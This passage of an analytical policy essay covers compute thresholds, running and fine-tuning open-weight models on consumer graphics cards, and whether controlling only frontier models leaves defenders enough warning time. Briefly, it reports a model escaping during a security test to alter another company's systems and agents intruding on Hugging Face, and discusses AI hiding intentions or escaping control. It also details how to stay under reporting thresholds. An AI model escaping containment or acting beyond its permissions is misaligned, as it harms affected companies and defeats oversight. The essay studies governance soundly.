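| 16x | 970 | 61 | 4 | under 1 |
| 60x | 970 | 16 | under 1 | under 1 |

A thousand chips fill part of a data centre, but a university department or a small company could own 27, and inspectors would mostly visit people who were doing nothing dangerous. Barnett expects that compute controls would fail altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

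The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their trend was no evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones, and the gains may shrink at small scales. But regulators wouldn't know which row applied. If they lowered the limit by a factor of 3 each year while the true rate was 16, the limit would be 28 times too high after two years. Kembery pointed out in 2024 that nobody had settled what evidence or procedure should govern such adjustments. Banning research into better algorithms would target g directly, and Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need a ban of this kind.

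Regulators could instead include the compute used to train the original model when they assess a modified one, as Aguirre's cumulative total does. This closes the loophole for honest developers, but it also puts every small business that adapts a large open model in the same class as the company that trained it. Regulators could exempt minor modifications, but turning a chat model into an agent may take so little compute that it would be exempt too.

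Compute inherited through distillation is harder to count, because developers often don't disclose which models theirs learned from, and outsiders struggle to prove it, as the dispute over Kimi K3 showed. It's unclear how much of a teacher model's training compute should count toward a student that learned from a few thousand of its answers. Counting inherited compute also doesn't address efficiency gains, because a developer who trains a model from scratch with better algorithms has no inherited compute to count.

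Regulators could instead test what a model can do, however it was trained. Training computation is a crude guide to ability. Mertens and colleagues found about a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same company, even after allowing for release date. Tests could also catch dangerous narrow models, which may need very little computation. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP.

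But developers can count FLOP before training starts, while a test needs a model that is at least partly trained. If the model fails, the dangerous weights already exist, and Barnett argues that a state would find it very hard to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A model that passes may still become dangerous later, because fine-tuning can bring out capabilities the testers didn't see.

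Most practical schemes would probably combine compute thresholds with capability tests, using the threshold to decide which developers must submit their models for testing. This spares small projects and focuses scrutiny on the large training runs where new abilities tend to appear first. But the tests would miss anyone who reached a dangerous level of capability with an efficient run below the threshold, or who started from somebody else's weights and told no one.

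## What ordinary hardware can run and train

Aguirre's reporting rule, which starts at the speed of about 1,000 H100s, would not cover someone who secretly runs downloaded weights on a gaming PC. A top gaming card does AI arithmetic at roughly a fifth of an H100's speed, so a person could own nearly 5,000 of these cards without having to report anything. Memory mostly limits which models people can run on such equipment, and arithmetic speed mostly limits which ones they can train.

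### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The weights take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB, which is too much for any gaming card. Quantisation shrinks the model by rounding its weights. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 values, which the software multiplies by a scale shared across a small group of weights. The 30-billion-parameter model then needs 15 GB and fits on a card with 24 GB. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.6, still needs 500 GB at 4 bits, or the memory of 21 such cards.

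The card also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the task. For each token in the record of its work, the model stores intermediate results in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, only 16 of the 64 layers keep such a record. From the layer sizes that Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, has published, each token takes

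2 × 16 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes

A record of 64,000 tokens therefore takes about 4 GB. The 4-bit weights of this model take 18 GB, somewhat more than the formula gives, because some parts use more than 4 bits per weight. The total of 22 GB just fits on a 24 GB card. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) gives the same limit of 64,000 tokens for a 24 GB card, and 262,000 tokens for a 32 GB card.

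Rounding a model's weights makes it somewhat less capable. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that rounding to 4 bits lowers scores by one to three points on a composite index where the best models that fit on a laptop scored 47. Developers have since gone well below 4 bits. HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that takes up 5.9 GB because each weight has three possible values. Its developer, PrismML, showed it finding and fixing a software bug and testing the fix, using 180 tool calls and no internet connection. A single demonstration by the developer is weak evidence of reliability, but a file of that size would fit on a cheap gaming card.

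### Why sparse models run faster

A computer produces text one token at a time, and for each token it has to read every weight that the model uses. Its speed therefore can't exceed

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights

unless it uses some trick to produce several tokens at once. The 2024 model Llama 3 70B takes about 40 GB at 4 bits and uses all of its weights every time. On a MacBook that reads 546 GB per second, the ceiling is about 14 tokens per second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports actual speeds of 8 to 12 for models of this size.

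Sparse models avoid reading most of their weights for each token because their layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and only a few of them run at a time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion per token, so it runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same laptop. It still needs 63 GB of memory, because the next token may use different experts.

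Some software partly avoids this requirement by keeping only the most-used experts on the graphics card and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a project that runs a 125-billion-parameter model this way on a 12 GB card in a PC with at least 32 GB of ordinary memory. Its developer claims 50 to 90 tokens per second. Hackaday had some trouble installing Strata, and the model got facts about Hackaday wrong.

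Another trick is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This helps most with models that use all their weights for every token. Without it, Qwen3.8-27B would be limited to about 100 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which reads about 1,800 GB per second from memory.

### How long the frontier takes to reach a gaming card

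In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It worked out the largest model that would fit on such a card at 4 bits per parameter, which was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models within those limits and another through the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the average time between the two lines.

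The lag was about 6 months on a composite index, 7 months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 months in a ranking based on users' preferences. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. It also assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens, which is too short for most agents. A longer context would have left less memory for weights on 2025 graphics cards. This matters less now, because Qwen3.8-27B needs less than a tenth as much cache per token as Epoch AI assumed.

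Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated the study, but other results from 2026 suggest a similar lag. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42 on its index, compared with 57 for the best closed models. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes this as comparable to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In Qwen's own tests, the later Qwen3.8-27B scored a little below Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model about half a year older, on command-line work (73.0% against 78.2%) and well below it on a broad exam (30.8% against 40.0%).

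These gains came almost entirely from the models. The largest memory available in a MacBook stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026, while the score of the best open model that would run on one rose from 10 to 47. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The scores do show clear improvement, but a score of 40 on the index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. Even if a regime stopped the sale of better home computers, the ones people already own would become more useful with each release of weights.

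### The best agents for one machine

The strongest agentic model for a single card at the end of 2026 is probably Qwen4-35B-A3B, which *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) presented on Hugging Face in December. It has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, plus a lookup table of about 22 billion more that can stay on the computer's disk. Unsloth's guide to running the model at home, *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, recommends a 4-bit version for devices with 24 GB. The model should produce roughly 70 to 100 tokens per second on the MacBook if it reaches the same fraction of its theoretical speed as gpt-oss-120b does.

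The table compares it with other models that fit on one machine. Most of the scores come from the models' developers, who used different scaffolds. A dash means the figure is missing.

| Model | Parameters: total (active) | Memory for weights | DeepSWE 1.1 | Other agentic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, Apr 2026 | 27 billion (all) | 15 GB at 4 bits | 13.3% | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 63.4% |
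| Qwen3.8-27B, Aug 2026 | 27 billion (all) | 18 GB at 4 bits | 42.2% | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 73.0% |
| Flint 1.1 | 39.8 billion (2.5 billion) | 24 GB at 4 bits | – | MCP-Atlas, 66.8% |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, Dec 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion), plus lookup table | 20.5 to 24.7 GB at 4 bits | 61.8% | Terminal-Bench 4.1, 21.2% |

The DeepSWE score of models that fit on a 24 GB card more than quadrupled in under eight months. Qwen4 scored 61.8%, close to the 69% for Kimi K3, which has 80 times as many parameters, though the versions of the test may differ. The gap is much wider on harder work. Qwen4 solved 21.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, while Moonshot claims 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the previous version.

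A desktop or laptop with 128 GB of memory can hold larger models, but it isn't clear that they make better agents. In May 2026, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to 81 GB, was only one index point ahead of the 15 GB Qwen3.6-27B. Microsoft has released MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a coding agent for such machines, and recommends more than 120 GB of memory for it. The matching version of Microsoft's laptop costs $5,899, and memory prices are high, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、ローカル実行できるコーディングAIを公開* (2026). The extra memory may be more useful for running Qwen4 at 8 bits, which takes about 40 GB and avoids most of the rounding loss.

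Scaffolds are just as easy to get. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* explains how to connect Flint 1.1 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with one command. The model runs on the user's machine, and the requests never reach Anthropic's models.

### What one card can train

Training a model takes more memory than running it. The usual method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, the direction in which to change it, and running averages of past changes. For Qwen3.8-27B, that comes to about 432 GB.

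Low-rank adapters, the kind of small add-on that Mehta and colleagues trained for Kimi K2.7 Code, avoid most of this. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices beside each large one. If W is a matrix of weights with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. When d and k are both 5,120 and r is 16, W has 26 million numbers, but B and A together have only 164,000, or 0.6% as many. An adapter of that proportion for Qwen3.8-27B would need under 3 GB for training. Together with the 4-bit weights, that makes about 21 GB, which leaves 3 GB on a 24 GB card for the intermediate results of the training examples, or 11 GB on a 32 GB card. Recordings of agents are long, about 18,000 tokens each in Pan and colleagues' experiment, so the smaller card would probably have to use shortened ones.

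A gaming card can also handle the computation for supervised training. Pan and colleagues' run would take it about 30 hours. Zhao and colleagues used far more recordings to train a sparse 30-billion-parameter model. If the recordings were about as long as Pan and colleagues', one pass would take the card three days to two weeks, depending on how efficiently it handled a sparse model. An adapter might learn less than the full training they used, but someone at home could plausibly get much of the improvement they reported.

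Fine-tuning doesn't take much skill either. Unsloth offers a free desktop program for training Qwen4, and Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model includes an instruction that a user can paste into a coding agent, which then fine-tunes the model on rented machines.

Reinforcement learning is much harder at home, even though an adapter keeps its memory needs modest. The recordings for supervised training already exist, so the card can process all the tokens in a recording at once, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate every attempt one token at a time. Together AI's run on a 32-billion-parameter model would take a single gaming card about five years. The same amount of training for a 4-billion-parameter model, like the one in *Arctic-SWE*, might take eight months. The home computer would also have to run all the tests.

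Renting data-centre chips removes most of these limits cheaply. A server with eight H100s costs $16 to $32 an hour at the prices used earlier, and could finish Pan and colleagues' training in under an hour. It also has 640 GB of memory, enough to run Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits. Kimi K3 would need about three such servers, at $48 to $96 an hour. But the chips' owner can ask who the customer is, so rented training is less clearly outside regulation than training at home.

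### Where home agents fail

Small models handle short, routine jobs much better than long ones. For *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a programmer tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. All three passed nearly every check on calling a tool correctly. The smallest passed only three of six checks in an agent loop, or five when it reasoned before answering. But reasoning made other results worse. When the largest model reasoned, it wrote five working functions out of ten in 14 minutes, compared with all ten in 51 seconds without reasoning.

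Ellis (2026), who runs a small software company, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that the professional graphics card he bought for local models paid for itself within two or three months. He still can't trust the models unsupervised, because they invent things and get stuck in endless loops, most often after quantisation to fit a consumer card. Microsoft, by contrast, found that its 3-bit coding model did about as well as the full version on two benchmarks. These findings can be compatible, since a loop that ruined one long job in ten would barely change a benchmark score. Ellis wrote in June, before Qwen3.8 and Qwen4, so the problem may now be less severe.

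Long tasks are also slow. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that speed falls by 30% to 50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps would need about half an hour at 50 tokens per second, plus the time its tools take to run. That delay is inconvenient for a programmer waiting for the result but hardly matters to a criminal who can leave the machine on overnight.

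### How many agents fit on a machine

One copy of the weights can serve several agents, because the card can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each agent needs its own cache. On a 32 GB card, Qwen3.8-27B leaves about 12 GB for caches after the weights and other overheads. With the cache stored at 8 bits per number, that is enough for about 366,000 tokens, or five agents with 64,000 tokens each. More agents could take turns while others wait for their tools.

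The next table extends this to larger collections of cards. It uses Epoch AI's 2025 price of $2,500 per card and the RTX 5090's rated power of 575 watts, and excludes the price and power use of the computers' other parts.

| Cards | Agents at once | Cost of cards | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $2,500 | 0.6 kW |
| 4 | 20 | $10,000 | 2.3 kW |
| 100 | 500 | $250,000 | 58 kW |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | $2.5 million | 575 kW |

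A household could manage the first two rows, and a small company or criminal group could manage the third. The last row needs as much electricity as several hundred homes, so the power company and the seller of the cards would notice. But its speed is only a fifth of the threshold for Aguirre's reporting rule. Someone could run nearly 25,000 of these agents before the rule applied, because he set the threshold with large models in mind.

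The number of agents per chip is also likely to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If home hardware improved at the same rate, 5,000 agents would need about 570 cards next year.

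Limits on hardware offer almost no protection against harms that need only one agent, such as breaking into a single poorly defended company, once a capable enough model fits on one graphics card. Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack of this kind in one of ten attempts, is far too large to fit on one card. If the lag Epoch AI measured also holds for hacking, a model that does fit could match that result within about a year, though small models' weakness at long tasks may delay it.

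Harms that need thousands of agents at once, such as attacking many companies before any of them can warn the others, take millions of dollars of equipment or a large rental account. A regime has a much better chance of finding such equipment or accounts if it sets its reporting threshold low enough. It has less chance when the harm can be done slowly. Twenty agents in one house can do as much work in 250 days as 5,000 agents do in one day, which would suit a patient fraudster working through a list of victims.

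## Whether controlling only the most capable models is enough

A regime could control only the most capable models and give up on controlling home computers and weights that are already public. It would cap or license the largest training runs and keep the resulting models on guarded servers, while anyone could still download weaker general models. If this is enough, the objection from open release is much weaker. Otherwise, the regime has to restrict the weights of models well below the frontier, which is harder and limits freedom more.

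### The case from warning time

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open models add little to the risk of an AI takeover. He says nobody yet knows how to align AI, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what people intend, so the big companies have no solution for hobbyists with open weights to undermine. If the companies find one, their lead of about six months gives them time to warn everyone and prepare before equally capable open models appear. Even after that, the companies' own models will be stronger than the open ones.

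They will also have far more computers. Based on arithmetic speed alone, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run about 2.5 million small agents, while a criminal group with 100 gaming cards could run about 500.

Alexander is less worried than he was in 2016, when he feared that anybody with a leading model could become a frontier developer. Now, he writes, they can use the model but not improve upon it. That is too strong, because open models do get better after release, as Surge AI's further training of Kimi K2.7 Code showed. A lead measured on release day therefore somewhat overstates how much warning there is. But he is right that such training doesn't produce the next generation of models.

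For misuse, Alexander relies on politics more than on the lead. He thinks governments are much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so he would save political effort for dangers where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. He includes takeover among these because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He leaves out hacking because governments would step in after criminals had done some billions of dollars of damage. He is neutral on open weights for now, although he doubts that they can last.

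### Using the lead to adapt

AI policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) explains why controls might work at the frontier and fail below it. Toner separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time. These take more and more computation, so there are few of them and they are easy to find. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to keep a certain ability scarce, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, but any such ability gets cheaper every year.

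She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent attempt to keep misusable AI from terrorists would likewise require watching more and more people.

Her alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer. If people can clearly foresee a capability at time F and it becomes widely available at time W, society has

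B = W − F

to put defences in place, and they arrive in time if they take less than B. Suppose experts foresee a capability three months before a frontier model has it, and open models follow six months after that. Defenders then have nine months. Better forecasting makes F earlier, and delaying open release makes W later. Toner supports both, so she isn't against every restriction on weights, only against restrictions meant to last forever. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already proposed adaptation as a complement to controls, partly because controlling diffusion gets less feasible as the number of developers grows.

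Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, are more sceptical of controls. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that nonproliferation delays the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most and depends on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that makes training cheaper could undo it. They would instead fund resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This would include AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws in tech companies' products and elsewhere, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

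Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds other software masses of odd input until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

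The weak point of their plan is implementation, because a few months of warning help little if the government doesn't use them. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They describe the American government as bad at all of this, which is why a quick order to a few AI companies looks so tempting.

They also don't endorse frontier-only control in Aguirre's sense. They regard testing before release and export controls on chips as fairly modest measures, but they object to licensing models. Brooks, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, rejects even voluntary closure of the best models and warns of a "digital feudalism" in which users can't inspect or change the services they depend on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), however, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that nonproliferation may be necessary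 if AI becomes a superintelligence, and that the open releases they favour could then let it escape control. They consider that possibility speculative, so their case for resilience mostly concerns misuse and gives little guidance on rules meant to prevent superintelligence.

### What defenders did with the lead in 2026

The warning-time argument had its first large test in software security. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla shipped fixes for these flaws to hundreds of millions of users before a comparable open model, GLM-5.2, came out four months after Opus 4.6.

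Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview to about 200 vetted organisations for defensive work only. By late May they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, including one 27 years old, according to SecureWorld's *Alert* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws of this severity published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Mozilla had previously aimed only to make attacks on Firefox too expensive for nearly everyone, but its *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

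Firefox is close to an ideal case, though, because one organisation can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to nearly every user. In *a year to fix security*, jyn says that the early-access programmes have done a lot of good, but that getting the fixes installed is the hard part that remains. Publishing a fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as Epoch AI found when it tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox.

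Other defenders are much slower than Mozilla. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. AISI calls the few months by which open models lag "preparation time" for defenders, but that may be far too short for a hospital that runs old equipment, even if it is plenty for a browser.

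Attackers have started to use models that trail the most capable ones. The security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. These cases show that a lead over such models doesn't prevent attacks that use them, but not that attackers are gaining on defenders overall. Showing that would require figures on losses with and without AI.

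### Where defence takes longer than the lead

A buffer of several months is too short for a threat that takes years to prepare for. In Anthropic's July statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that biology may pose such a threat, because a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He writes that defence would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce Covid-19 vaccines. A stronger model could help defenders design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people.

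This harm depends on what the attacker's model can do, no matter how far ahead the defenders' model is. Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release and opposes banning open-weight models as a category.

Much depends on his phrase "widely available materials". Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker must obtain materials and equipment and have practical laboratory skill, and that society can watch for these steps now. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks and monitoring for outbreaks. These should take less time than developing a new vaccine. But if attackers don't need to order anything a supplier would screen, the quickest of these defences fails and only the slower ones remain.

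The time to prepare may also be shorter than it sounds. Toner thought in 2025 that society could already foresee models that help novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that ability had begun. Open models are less than a year behind, so much of that buffer is probably gone by late 2026, unless the laboratory work is harder than the models' test results suggest.

Alexander is less worried about bioterrorism, because most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks killed no one. He also expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should frighten governments into a ban before a large one is possible.

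His own best objection is that attacks are so rare that none may happen in between. If attempts come at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the interval between the two levels lasts T years, the chance of at least one warning attack is

1 − e^(−λT)

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, that is only 39%. With four attempts a year, it is 98%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks that hacking alone will get people's attention. He may be right about both, but investigators would have to discover that the attacker had used AI, and a ban would stop only later releases. Under his plan, people could therefore still do whatever the last general model released before the ban makes possible, including what they learn to do with it later.

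### Agents that nobody controls

Loss of control is harder to fit into a plan for adaptation, and Toner explicitly leaves it out of hers. She writes that people have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines smarter than humans.

The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) argues that there is no plan for this risk in open models. A company's precautions apply only to its own systems. Even if Anthropic keeps Claude perfectly under control, many other people will run powerful open models, and some will take no precautions. The world can learn from a lead of several months that such agents are coming, but not how to stop them.

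Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested to the post's author that if a minor developer released weights in 2028 as capable as the leading model of February 2027, an "army of superintelligences" would already be at work in the economy and the military. This army would probably catch any terrorist group using the open model, and could limit the damage if it didn't. The post objects that this would require surveillance of most of the world's AI users, which no single country could impose. It also points out that models are beginning to help with bioweapons now, while the army does not exist.

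A tool-only regime can't use Kokotajlo's defence, because it forbids the army of AI agents that defence relies on. If its cap on capabilities held, it would also keep the most dangerous open models from existing. Defenders would still face unsupervised agents at or below the cap, and might have nothing much stronger to use against them.

### When the frontier stops moving

Suppose the best closed model has ability C(t) at time t, and open models reach the same level after a lag of τ. Their ability is then C(t − τ), and the defenders' lead is

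C(t) − C(t − τ)

The lead exists only because C keeps rising. If a cap freezes the frontier, C stops rising and the lead shrinks to zero after a time τ. If the lag is six months, the regime would have no warning time left half a year after the cap took effect.

The history of open models fits this picture. According to Cloutier and colleagues, a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance. They found that each generation of open models took half as long to catch up as the one before. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks. A cap would prevent the next advance, so the gap would not reopen.

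But if rules stop the leading developers from advancing, those behind them have less to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) identifies three ways a developer with little computation can keep up: making its own discoveries, copying the leaders' methods and training on the outputs of their models. Only the first can take it past the leaders, and Epoch AI thinks this one favours companies with the most computation, because they can run more experiments and hire the best-paid researchers.

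Developers can copy a capability quickly once someone has shown that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation probably reduces the computation a developer needs several-fold, but not enough to close the tenfold gap between many open developers and the leaders.

This reply is a good argument that followers would not overtake the frontier, but a weak one that they would not reach it. They could still imitate the last models trained before the freeze, and people would still know the methods behind those models. Followers with a tenth of the leaders' computation and no better teacher model than they have now could close the gap through better methods alone, in about two years if training efficiency improved 3x a year, or ten months at 16x. Licensed companies could slow this by keeping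 their best models from the public. Small models would also take longer to catch up, because distillation works less well on them. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on the AIME 2024 math competition, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 29%.

Followers may also decide not to publish everything they build. Alibaba and Tencent, like Moonshot, have reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, according to Ding and Anderson, and Alibaba withheld the weights of one edition of its flagship Qwen series. So a freeze would remove the mechanism that has kept the best public models behind, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to the public release of a model at the cap.

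Losing the lead does no harm if models at the cap are safe for anyone to have, including people who remove the models' refusals and build agents around them. Aguirre's cap is far too high for that, because a general model just below it could still be excellent at hacking or virology.

A regime could preserve a lead by setting two limits. The higher one would apply to models that licensed organisations may train and use under guard, and the lower one to models that anyone may publish. If the higher limit were Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 FLOP and the lower one a tenth of that, the guarded models would stay about 15 months ahead, assuming that methods improve sixfold a year and both sides benefit equally. However, the lower limit restricts the weights of general models. Once the frontier stops advancing, controlling it no longer provides warning time by itself, and preserving that time requires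 controlling releases as well.

### Defenders who follow the rules

A lead in capability also helps defenders only if they are allowed to use it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its progress to better models and to much better ways of steering them, running them at scale and filtering out their false alarms. So part of the gain came from letting models work through many steps on their own. A tool-only regime would forbid or burden that use, while criminals would keep using the agents they had downloaded.

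Defenders could probably manage the burden of approving each step when they use AI to find flaws. Suppose each attempt takes 100 steps, a person needs half a minute to approve a step, and one attempt in 50 finds a serious flaw. The 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found would then have taken about 420,000 hours of approvals, or roughly one full-time employee for a year at each of the 200 organisations. Amazon wouldn't notice that expense, but a hospital or a volunteer project that maintains widely used software would.

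During an attack, however, an agent that has entered a network can take its next step within seconds, so a defender who waits for approval before each response may be too late. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. A rule against such use, or against publishing such weights, would take this option away from law-abiding defenders.

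Aguirre's licensing scheme could allow some defensive agents. A security company might get one approved in tier RT-2 and then sell protection to hospitals. But a very capable general agent would fall in RT-3, which requires guarantees that nobody can yet give, and its developer would be strictly liable if it crashed a hospital's network. An exemption for defence would solve this but create a new risk, since an agent that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for a thief. Narrow tools such as fuzzers avoid the problem, although they can't do everything a general agent can.

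### What each aim needs

Whether a regime must restrict general weights depends on which of three aims it has. In the table, frontier-only control caps training and guards access to the most capable models, but allows free release below that level. Control of all general weights also bans publishing any new general model. Neither policy removes the copies people already have.

| Aim | What it needs | Frontier-only control | Control of all general weights |
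|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing superintelligence | Nobody trains a system past the cap | Enough, if superintelligence takes more computation than anyone can hide and unregulated agents don't greatly speed up research | Unnecessary on the same assumption; otherwise it buys time by keeping better research agents out of circulation |
| Preventing capable autonomous agents | Agents above a chosen level of ability stay rare, wherever people run them | Enough only if the cap is below that level; otherwise released models will reach it and their users can make them act | Necessary if the cap is above that level; works if the ban begins before open models get there and states can enforce it |
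| Limiting misuse | Dangerous abilities stay scarce until defences are ready | Enough for harms that defenders can prepare for within the lead, if the frontier keeps moving and they may use its models | Necessary for harms that take years to prepare for, if general models add much to what narrow models and existing weights already allow |

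## Keeping narrow models open and general models closed

A ban on publishing new general models would hurt many people who have no interest in building a dangerous agent. Programmers would lose cheap models they can run at home, hospitals would lose models that keep patient records on their own machines, and small companies would have no recent models to adapt. Most proposed compromises therefore leave some models open. They differ over whether access should depend on a model's breadth, its measured danger, its age or who the user is.

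### Sharing a model without publishing it

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues first set out this line of thought fully in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They expected that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. They argued that developers could find other ways to provide much of what people hope to gain from open release, such as outside scrutiny, faster research and wider control over the technology.

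Staged release is the oldest of these. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. It couldn't take back a version once it was out, but it could still have withheld the next one. Staged release may fail to reveal a danger if the small version lacks the abilities that make the large one dangerous, and other people may build the large version before the developer releases it. By August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy of the largest GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing.

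Today the stages are more often kinds of access. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for 12 days before publishing the weights, and could have withdrawn the model during that time. Twelve days is probably too short. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a case involving Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that Meta began selling on 9 July. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. If Meta had followed Moonshot's timetable, the weights would have been public for two weeks by then.

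Supervised access limits who can use a model. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model to researchers whose applications it had approved, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. If each of n recipients independently leaks the weights with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10%. With 500 recipients, it is 92%. Downloads for approved researchers can therefore work for a few laboratories, but not for a whole academic field.

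Keeping the weights on a guarded server avoids this problem. Researchers can still fine-tune the model there, which they need to do to find out whether a passive model can be turned into an agent. But whoever runs the server sees every experiment and could refuse an embarrassing one, so a public body would be a better host than the developer.

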